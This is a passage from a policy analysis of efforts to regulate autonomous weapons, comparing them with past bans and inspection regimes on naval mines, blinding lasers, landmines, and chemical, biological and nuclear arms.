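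**Ukraine** did not vote against the resolution either. It has a strong military reason to be cautious about a ban, because it is fighting a larger army and jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots. A treaty that Ukraine obeyed and Russia did not would endanger Ukraine. However, much of the software that helps against jamming only keeps a drone on a target that its pilot has already picked, so a well-drafted ban would still allow this software. Ukraine would have more to lose from a ban on drones that search for targets by themselves.

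The ICRC wants a binding treaty, and its most distinctive demand is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which a machine could reliably recognise such a soldier. It also fears that armed groups and police forces would acquire these weapons. It repeated its warning in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), on the third day of the conference.

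A military critic might reply that artillery can't recognise a surrender either. That is true, but a person chooses where and when to fire it, and can stop when a white flag goes up. The critic's point is stronger for an autonomous gun that guards a minefield or a fortified line with no civilians nearby, and the ICRC's proposed ban has no exception for that case.

Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline. Before the conference, it called any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Its best argument is that armies are buying and using these weapons now, so each year of talks lets them set the rules through practice. Yet if the treaty's supporters had rejected the compromise, they would probably have left Geneva with no mandate, because the United States and Russia would still have refused a protocol. Rejecting it would have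 made sense only as a first step towards negotiations elsewhere.

### Voluntary rules

The United States can point to several existing voluntary rules. The oldest is DoDD 3000.09, a directive on autonomy in weapons that the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Sari's 2026 paper cites the version of 25 January 2023. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. It sets a loose standard of human judgment and requires realistic testing. It also requires a review by senior officials, which the deputy secretary of defence can waive in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can make the update that the White House ordered in 2026 without asking Congress or any ally.

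The American Political Declaration on military AI extends some of these ideas to other countries. Close to 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, including Ukraine but not Russia or China. They agree to conduct legal reviews, test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, including decision support as well as weapons. It does not require governments to report, and those that ignore it face no consequence beyond embarrassment.

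The third effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | Endorsements | Who declined |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States | China and around 30 others |
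| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | The United States, China and others |

The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague. The Hague document was a general call for responsible use, and some governments may have left because the later documents made more specific, practical commitments. The change of government in Washington probably mattered too.

This record weakens the American case for voluntary rules. Their main advantage should be attracting powers that would never ratify a treaty, but in A Coruña both the United States and China declined to endorse a nonbinding document. Voluntary rules may still improve practice in the armies that accept them. Testing requirements and regular legal reviews can prevent accidents even if no other country checks them, but they do much less to reassure a rival, which has to take the army's word that it follows them.

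### A treaty without the major military powers

Supporters of a ban could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves. A group of governments did this for landmines in the 1990s, and the General Assembly did it for nuclear weapons in 2017. Edwards reports that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged states to use every route "both within and beyond" the CCW. Belgium warned before the conference that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW.

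If countries negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, no opponent could remove a paragraph by threatening to object. The treaty could ban autonomous weapons that target people, cover manufacturing and sales as well as use, and set up inspections. It would bind many countries that buy drones or make parts for them. A manufacturer in a member state could no longer legally supply a prohibited weapon to a country that had not joined. A company in a non-member state might also decide that making one controllable version for all customers is cheaper than making two versions.

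The drawback is that the United States, Russia, China and Israel would almost certainly stay out, as would many of the states that feel threatened by them. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, as ThePrint notes. They might not sign a new treaty that limited their drones. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because competing forums could deepen the divisions between states. India and South Korea also oppose splitting the talks.

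Such a treaty would have little direct effect on a war between major powers. Countries with the least to hide would also find it easiest to agree on inspections, so the inspections would be a poor test of whether rivals can trust each other. They would still be useful for trying out methods, such as showing inspectors an attack record without revealing how the weapon works.

For now, the stronger option is probably to use the two-year mandate while preparing a treaty outside the CCW. If the supporters left at once, the United States and Russia could blame them for abandoning talks that had just produced a mandate. If they stay without an alternative, both governments lose nothing by refusing a protocol in 2028. A finished draft that 70 or more countries were ready to sign elsewhere would give both governments a reason to bargain, since they could influence its wording only while the talks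 stayed in the CCW.

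## Blinding lasers and mines: weapons bans without inspectors

Governments have banned or restricted several weapons without setting up an inspectorate. Three such agreements are closely relevant to autonomous weapons: the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines, the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers and the 1997 landmine treaty. The convention on naval mines failed in its first major war, while the laser protocol has largely held. The landmine treaty worked fairly well for about 25 years, until five countries that border Russia left it within a two-month period.

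### Naval mines, 1907

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. The navy that lays it cannot know which ship that will be, so the mine is an autonomous weapon in the broad sense. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose and drifted along the coast of neutral China. China told the 1907 peace conference in The Hague that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its civilians.

The conference agreed on a convention whose official text the U.S. State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Its main rules were:

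- Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.
- Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.
- No navy may mine an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping".
- Navies must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful ships.
- After the war, countries must clear the mines.

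The one-hour rule limits how long a weapon may act on its own, and the ICRC now proposes a similar limit for autonomous weapons. Breaches of the first two rules also left good evidence. If a mine washed up on a beach and could still explode, one of those rules had been broken, and the mine's design often showed which navy had laid it.

The rule on commercial shipping was much weaker because it depended on intent. According to an introduction to the convention on the legal site lagen.nu, a navy could evade the rule just by claiming another purpose. France and Germany refused to accept it.

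The most damaging loophole was Article 7, under which the convention applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it. Russia does not appear among the signatories in the American proclamation of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), so the convention did not legally bind anyone in the First World War. Bulgaria, which entered the war in 1915, had signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch government database Verdragenbank (*Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*).

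On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the First World War, a German ship laid mines off the coast of Suffolk. The mines sank a British cruiser the next morning. Britain accused Germany of endangering neutral ships, declared the whole North Sea a military area that November, and laid large minefields of its own. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway to trap German submarines. Thousands of loose mines drifted ashore in the neutral Netherlands during the war.

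Inspectors would hardly have helped, since everyone could see what was happening. Naval mines were too useful to give up, because they let a weak navy keep a strong one away from its coast and let Britain obstruct submarines it could not find. Autonomous weapons offer a similar advantage, because they can keep attacking where operators cannot stay in contact with them.

A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war but has shaped customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken customary law by laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours without notifying ships. The United States rejected the court's jurisdiction and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

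According to the study, the convention covers only contact mines, which effectively leaves out modern mines that react to a ship's sound or magnetic field. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become outdated in the same way if it defined them by a particular technique, such as machine learning.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

A fairly small laser can burn a person's retina from a kilometre or more away. By the early 1990s, several armies had or were developing lasers that could do this. A Chinese state company advertised that the tripod-mounted ZM-87 laser could injure eyes up to three kilometres away. The U.S. Army was developing a laser that soldiers could attach to a rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optics, but it could also have blinded a soldier looking through them.

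The CCW protocol of October 1995 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It also bans transferring them to anyone, but not developing, making or storing them. The protocol does not prohibit blinding as a side effect of another military use of lasers, or using a laser against binoculars or gunsights. Armies also kept their rangefinders and "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily.

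These exceptions are probably a large part of why the protocol passed by consensus. Armies gave up one narrow use of lasers and kept the uses they valued most. The Pentagon had also changed its position that September and renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. American soldiers and pilots would have been at serious risk if a cheap, portable blinding weapon spread. The ICRC had spent years collecting medical evidence, and the idea of deliberately blinding people disgusted the public. The same conference had failed to agree on landmines, so diplomats were probably glad to reach an agreement on lasers.

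No army is known to have used lasers to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale since then, but smaller incidents have been reported. In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing lasers at American aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes. China denied it. In 2023 the Philippines reported that a laser on a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. Even if both accusations were true, neither incident would clearly be a breach, because the injuries were not permanent. An investigator would also need to know what the laser was designed to do.

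A large-scale breach of the blinding laser ban would be much easier to detect, since army doctors would treat many soldiers with burned retinas. Doctors treating victims of an autonomous drone would see ordinary blast and shrapnel wounds, which wouldn't show that the weapon was autonomous.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) presents the protocol as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It points out that states banned an emerging weapon before anyone had used it, and that the ban did not hold back eye surgery or other peaceful uses of lasers. The second point is a good answer to India's worry that rules on weapons could stigmatise civilian technology. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon than autonomous weapons.

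A bigger problem for the comparison is that blinding lasers had less military value than autonomous weapons. An army can shoot an enemy soldier instead of blinding him, and it is still allowed to use a laser to disable a gunsight. Armies therefore lost very little by giving up blinding lasers. No lawful substitute does everything an autonomous weapon can, especially where jamming cuts off the operator. A ban in advance is also no longer possible, because navies have had the Phalanx, an autonomous gun, since 1980.

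### The landmine treaty, 1997

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or comes near it. In the mid-1990s, the CCW's consensus rule allowed only modest new limits on these mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada then sought a complete ban outside the CCW. In October 1996, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999.

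Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, develop, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, in war or peace. They must destroy their stocks within four years, except for a small number of mines kept for training. They must also clear their minefields within ten years, though they can ask for more time.

The treaty does not cover a mine that a soldier sets off by remote control. According to Human Rights Watch, one state told the campaigners who monitor the treaty that a soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision" before detonating such a mine. An autonomous weapons treaty would draw the same line between autonomous and remotely operated weapons, and inspectors would have the same difficulty applying it. The mine treaty allows the Claymore, an American mine that sprays steel balls, if a soldier fires it but not if a tripwire does. An inspector who found one in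 a warehouse could not tell how the army would use it. In the field, an inspector could see a tripwire but not a drone's autonomous mode.

Each member must report every year on its stocks, the mines it has kept for training, its minefields and its progress in destroying mines. No permanent inspectorate checks these reports. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the answer does not satisfy it, a majority at a meeting of the members can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts for up to 14 days.

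Thailand began this procedure in July 2025, after landmines injured several of its soldiers on the border with Cambodia. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) gives a detailed account. Thailand maintained that Cambodian troops had recently laid the mines, which were PMN-2s, a type that Thailand neither uses nor stores. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and that there had been no credible independent investigation. A British mine expert who looked at photographs of the mines judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. He also rejected the idea that floods could have cleaned old mines and neatly reburied them.

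An outsider could use the type and condition of the mines in the photographs as evidence of where the mines came from and when they were buried, but the photographs do not prove who laid them.

**Monitoring by campaigners.** The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of organisations in more than 100 countries, set up the Landmine Monitor in 1998. For the 2025 edition, more than a dozen researchers collected public information on over 30 countries. The campaign says the monitor is "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime", and it does not send researchers into war zones. Gubrud and Altmann still call the monitor the mine ban treaty's de facto verification mechanism, and want a similar group to monitor autonomous weapons.

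Such a group could collect sales brochures, export records, interviews with soldiers and photographs of wreckage to show that an army had bought drones with an autonomous mode. It would be much harder to find out whether the army had used that mode, because villagers and deminers would not come across the evidence in a field.

**Stockpiles.** By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). These figures depend largely on what governments declare, but destroying so many mines would have made little sense for states planning to use them secretly. Two members missed their deadlines, Greece in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and together they still had 3.6 million mines to destroy in December 2025, according to an ICBL statement (2025). Campaigners could publicize these failures and object to them, but had no power to make either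 country destroy its mines.

Counting destroyed weapons would be much less reassuring for autonomous weapons, because an army could delete the targeting software from 10,000 drones in front of journalists and reinstall it from a copy the next day.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 the Landmine Monitor listed 12 non-members that make or acquire mines, or have not ruled out doing so, and judged that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were probably active producers. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

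### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their armies needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later. He said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for changes.

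A member can leave by notifying the UN and explaining its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, unless the country is then at war, in which case it remains bound until the war ends. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) and the Landmine Monitor give these dates:

| Country | Notice | Withdrawal took effect | Said it would make mines |
|---|---|---|---|
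| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Yes |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Yes |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Yes |

The five countries' withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five used a lawful procedure, so better inspections would not have kept them in. The treaty had 162 members after Lebanon joined in 2026, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a notice from the British mine-clearance charity MAG.

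Some of their generals had recently seen no need to leave. The Latvian army recommended against withdrawal in January 2024, when its commander said that far more efficient weapons were available. Estonia's commander told members of parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish military wrote in 2022 that it did not regard these mines as critical. The governments may have wanted to send a signal to Russia, or to keep their options open in case the generals were wrong. A ban can become politically hard to defend once a neighbour starts a war, even if the army has little need for the banned weapon.

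In October 2026 Finland's military said it wanted to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). It hoped production would start in 2028, more than two years after Finland gave notice, so Russia has had plenty of warning. A country that left an autonomous weapons treaty might need only a software update to rearm, and its neighbours could lose their protection on the day the notice period ended. This is a reason to make the notice period in such a treaty much longer than six months.

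### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not use the same procedure as its neighbours because it was at war, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

Ukraine based its legal case on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a country leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had joined the landmine treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

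The ICBL rejects this argument. The landmine treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and prevents a country at war from leaving. Its drafters therefore had war in mind, even if Ukraine did not expect this one. The ICBL adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention makes Article 62 unavailable during armed conflict. That point is weaker, because Article 73 only leaves open how the outbreak of war affects treaties, but the case against the suspension is strong without it.

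There were growing signs that Ukraine used mines in 2024 and 2025, and UN News (2025) reported that drones had apparently laid some of them. The United States, which had restricted exports of anti-personnel mines since 1992, announced two deliveries of them to Ukraine in late 2024. Canada and the UN have rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, but the Landmine Monitor described other members' public reaction to the treaty's recent troubles as "relatively muted". Few governments want to punish Ukraine for breaking the treaty while it defends itself against Russia, which never joined.

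The 1907 convention avoided this problem by releasing every party as soon as one belligerent was outside the agreement, which made it useless. The landmine treaty took the opposite approach and bound Ukraine even though Russia had never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty would need one rule or the other, and neither is very attractive if the weapon could decide a battle.

### Can a norm bind without inspectors?

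Campaigners argue that a clear ban changes behaviour even if nobody inspects. Human Rights Watch expects a prohibition to stigmatise the weapon, which can influence armed groups and countries outside the treaty. Officers learn that the weapon is illegal, companies stop selling it, and a government that uses it has to deny it or explain why.

Landmines provide some support for this. The Monitor found new use by the governments of only four of the 31 countries that were outside the treaty in 2025: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Cambodia denied laying mines, though it could have defended them as a military necessity. However, a state can support the norm without committing itself to follow it. In 2024 Singapore voted for the annual UN resolution in favour of the treaty, but said that a blanket ban might be counterproductive and that it had a right to acquire arms for self-defence.

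Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had 1,891 of these casualties, according to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The total includes people hurt by old mines and by shells that failed to explode, so it does not measure how many governments broke the rules.

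The record fits well with the sceptical objection that these bans held mainly where armies had little use for the weapon. Blinding lasers added little to what a rifle could already do. Most countries that joined the landmine treaty were not expecting an invasion, and many that were expecting one never joined. Naval mines were valuable, and restrictions on them failed at once. Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty when they began to fear an attack, and Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty once the country was fighting for survival.

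However, a ban can reduce a weapon's value by prompting armies to adapt. The Latvian commander said that his forces had been working on alternatives to mines, and the Finnish military said in 2022 that it had adapted its operations to the restrictions. A ban on autonomous weapons might likewise push armies towards drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. Both armies in Ukraine already use such drones. They would replace only some autonomous weapons, since the cable limits their range and each drone still needs a pilot.

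Gubrud and Altmann expect different autonomous weapons to need different measures. They think transparency, inspections, technical safeguards and investigations of suspicious attacks would be enough for weapons that target people or less important military equipment, but they would consider stronger measures for weapons of strategic concern. By their reasoning, a weapon such as a swarm that could sink a fleet would put the most strain on a norm, because one successful violation could decide a war.

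The public disgust that helped to ban blinding lasers could also give the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people a better chance. But even this narrower ban would require armies to give up more than the laser protocol did. Small drones have become some of the most important weapons against infantry in Ukraine, and an army short of pilots would gain a lot if those drones could find soldiers by themselves.

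## Chemical, biological and nuclear arms treaties: what inspection could and could not catch

Governments have given foreign inspectors the right to inspect chemical and nuclear weapons, but not biological ones. Inspectors did well at counting and measuring declared objects, but much worse with hidden weapons and with equipment that also had a peaceful use. The software of an armed drone would present both problems.

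| Treaty | What inspectors could see | What they could not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing, because the treaty has no inspectors | A Soviet programme with tens of thousands of staff |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared weapons, their destruction, and chemical plants | Weapons that Syria did not declare |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missile bases, the destruction of missiles, and the gates of one plant in each country | A Russian cruise missile that appeared after the inspections ended |
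| New START, 2010 | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the number of warheads on a chosen missile | Stored warheads and short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not limit |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, making and storing biological weapons. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but a veto there can block any investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an inquiry.

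The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that also made vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to visit. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian scientists then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

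The best evidence of the wider programme was the account of Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four institutes in January 1991. They saw no weapons, but they did see fermenters and test chambers that looked too large for vaccine work. Their hosts offered civilian explanations.

Counting equipment would not have shown whether a country was complying with the ban on biological weapons, because a fermenter that grows a vaccine can also grow anthrax. A laboratory can also kill its cultures within hours and start again from a single frozen vial.

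From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have added checks. The 2001 draft would have required them to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept random visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. They were probably right about the determined cheat, given how little the experts could prove in 1991, but random visits would still have made cheating harder and riskier. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

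### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each new member must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them. It must also declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities.

Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. They count and seal the weapons and watch their destruction. At civilian plants they check equipment and records, and may take samples. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for a student conference, puts the world's declared stockpile at 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of it, a stock of rockets in Kentucky, in July 2023. Replacing destroyed nerve agent takes a plant and raw materials.

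Small quantities are harder for inspectors to detect. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under OPCW supervision in September 2017. Six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other member cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected country must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in within 108 hours. It may protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment or logging off computers.

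There is no public record of any member demanding a challenge inspection, although the OPCW must be ready for one and has reported to members on its readiness (OPCW, 2025). Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states hold back when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

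The procedure would work poorly for software. Traces of a nerve agent can stay in soil and concrete for years, but an army could replace the software on its drones well within 108 hours. The right to log off computers would also keep inspectors from seeing most of the evidence they needed.

### Syria: detection without enforcement

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. By 2014, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

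Assad's government had not declared everything. It also used chlorine, which the convention does not list. The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, so a waterworks may lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine that would be illegal to load into a helicopter and drop on a town. Inspectors could not have learned whether Assad planned to attack with chlorine by counting Syria's supply. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use sarin, which has no civilian use, to explain why AI is harder to inspect than chemicals. Chlorine is a closer match for a drone that can attack with or without an operator, because inspecting either one does not show how it will be used.

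Investigators could still identify many of the attacks afterwards. They interviewed survivors, tested samples and examined gas cylinders that had fallen through roofs. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Assad's forces had carried out several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. That November Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate.

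In April 2018, after an attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection would have been easier to defend legally, but it might not have found much. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three sites, a research centre in Barzah, in 2017 and reported nothing suspicious.

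The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. This was four years after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. The suspension had little effect on Assad, who stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government let inspectors visit nine sites in the first half of 2025. The members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

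A large contributor can weaken an inspectorate by withholding money, even if it never votes against it. In November 2026, twelve years after Syria's declared stockpile was gone, banned munitions there still had to be destroyed. The OPCW may have to pause that work because the United States has not paid its full contribution. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget.

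### The INF Treaty: telling two similar missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the closest precedent for a ban that prohibits one weapon but permits a nearly identical one. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. It permitted the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviet Union continued to make. The two missiles had first stages that looked alike, and both travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight.

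| | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | 2 | 3 |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 m | 3.07 m |
| Nuclear warheads | 3 | 1 |

American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union would hide banned SS-20 missiles in SS-25 canisters, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let inspectors check missiles at both assembly plants and bases.

The Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s in the closed city of Votkinsk and still assembled SS-25s there. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant for 13 years. They watched the gates day and night and patrolled the fence, but could not go inside. They weighed and measured any railcar leaving the plant that was large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20, and could X-ray it to find the length and diameter of the missile in the canister. Eight times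 a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, under similar rules.

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. On 1 March 1990 the Americans asked to scan a railcar with a missile inside. Soviet officials replied that the two sides had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. The railcar sat in a building under American observation for eight days before the plant moved it out without a scan. The Americans got the canister opened, but two more railcars left that day without scans. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and FAS reports that the scanner was working under new procedures by the end of the month. Both governments wanted the treaty to survive, and the inspectors could cite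 a written right.

**At the missile bases.** The Soviet Union turned some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where inspectors had no factory scanner. They measured neutrons instead. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, so a canister with three warheads produces a different pattern from a canister with one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, Americans measured the neutrons from known SS-20s and known SS-25s at two Soviet bases. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
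2. On later visits, a team of up to ten inspectors arrived at short notice and took readings outside the canisters.
3. Both sides compared the results with the benchmark. If they differed by no more than 50 percent, the missile counted as permitted.
4. If they differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
5. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

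The readings revealed very little about how the warheads worked, which must have made the readings easier for the Soviet military to accept. The random opening in the last step also protected the Americans against any trick that could fool the detector.

The United States and the Soviet Union used all 60 of their short-notice inspections in the first three years of the INF Treaty. By 1 June 1991 they had destroyed every missile the treaty covered, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

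The inspections ended in 2001, but the ban continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) records that, from 2014, the State Department accused Russia of having a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and in January 2019 invited journalists and foreign officers to look at the equipment. It told them that the missile's range was 480 km, just below the limit, but they could not verify this by looking at a canister. The United States left the treaty that August.

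Russia complained in turn that an American missile defence base in Romania used a type of launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the base lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire them. Russian inspectors had no right to check, and the Russian government never accepted the answer. About two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from the same type of launcher on land. The launch did little to reassure Russia, although the Pentagon maintained that the test equipment differed from the equipment in Romania.

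A similar argument would follow if a government claimed that its drones had no autonomous mode. One remedy is to build in a visible difference. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, the United States added rounded fairings to the wings of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise forbid remotely operated drones to carry a seeker that homes in on radar, and inspectors could check for one with an X-ray. This would not work for drones that find their targets by camera, because a pilot needs the camera too, and the chip that keeps a drone on the pilot's target when jamming cuts the link may also be able to search for targets.

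### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, each with a unique identifying number. On some inspections, the inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could see how many there were. If the host declared that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a neutron detector like the one described in *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

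By April 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START, close to the maximum allowed, according to FAS's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. A year later they had exchanged 21,727 notifications about missile movements and other activities.

The COVID-19 pandemic stopped inspections under New START in April 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States responded by closing its own sites to Russian inspectors (U.S. State Department, 2023). The U.S. State Department (2025) called the Russian suspension legally invalid and could not certify that Russia was complying. Satellite images could still show how many silos and submarines there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried.

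New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China declined to take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

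Little has happened since. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). At Shenzhen in November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which may be a small sign of movement.

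Even a full successor to New START would not let inspectors verify human control over a launch. New START inspectors counted missiles and warheads but had no right to examine how a launch order would reach the missiles.

### The Alva Myrdal Centre's study

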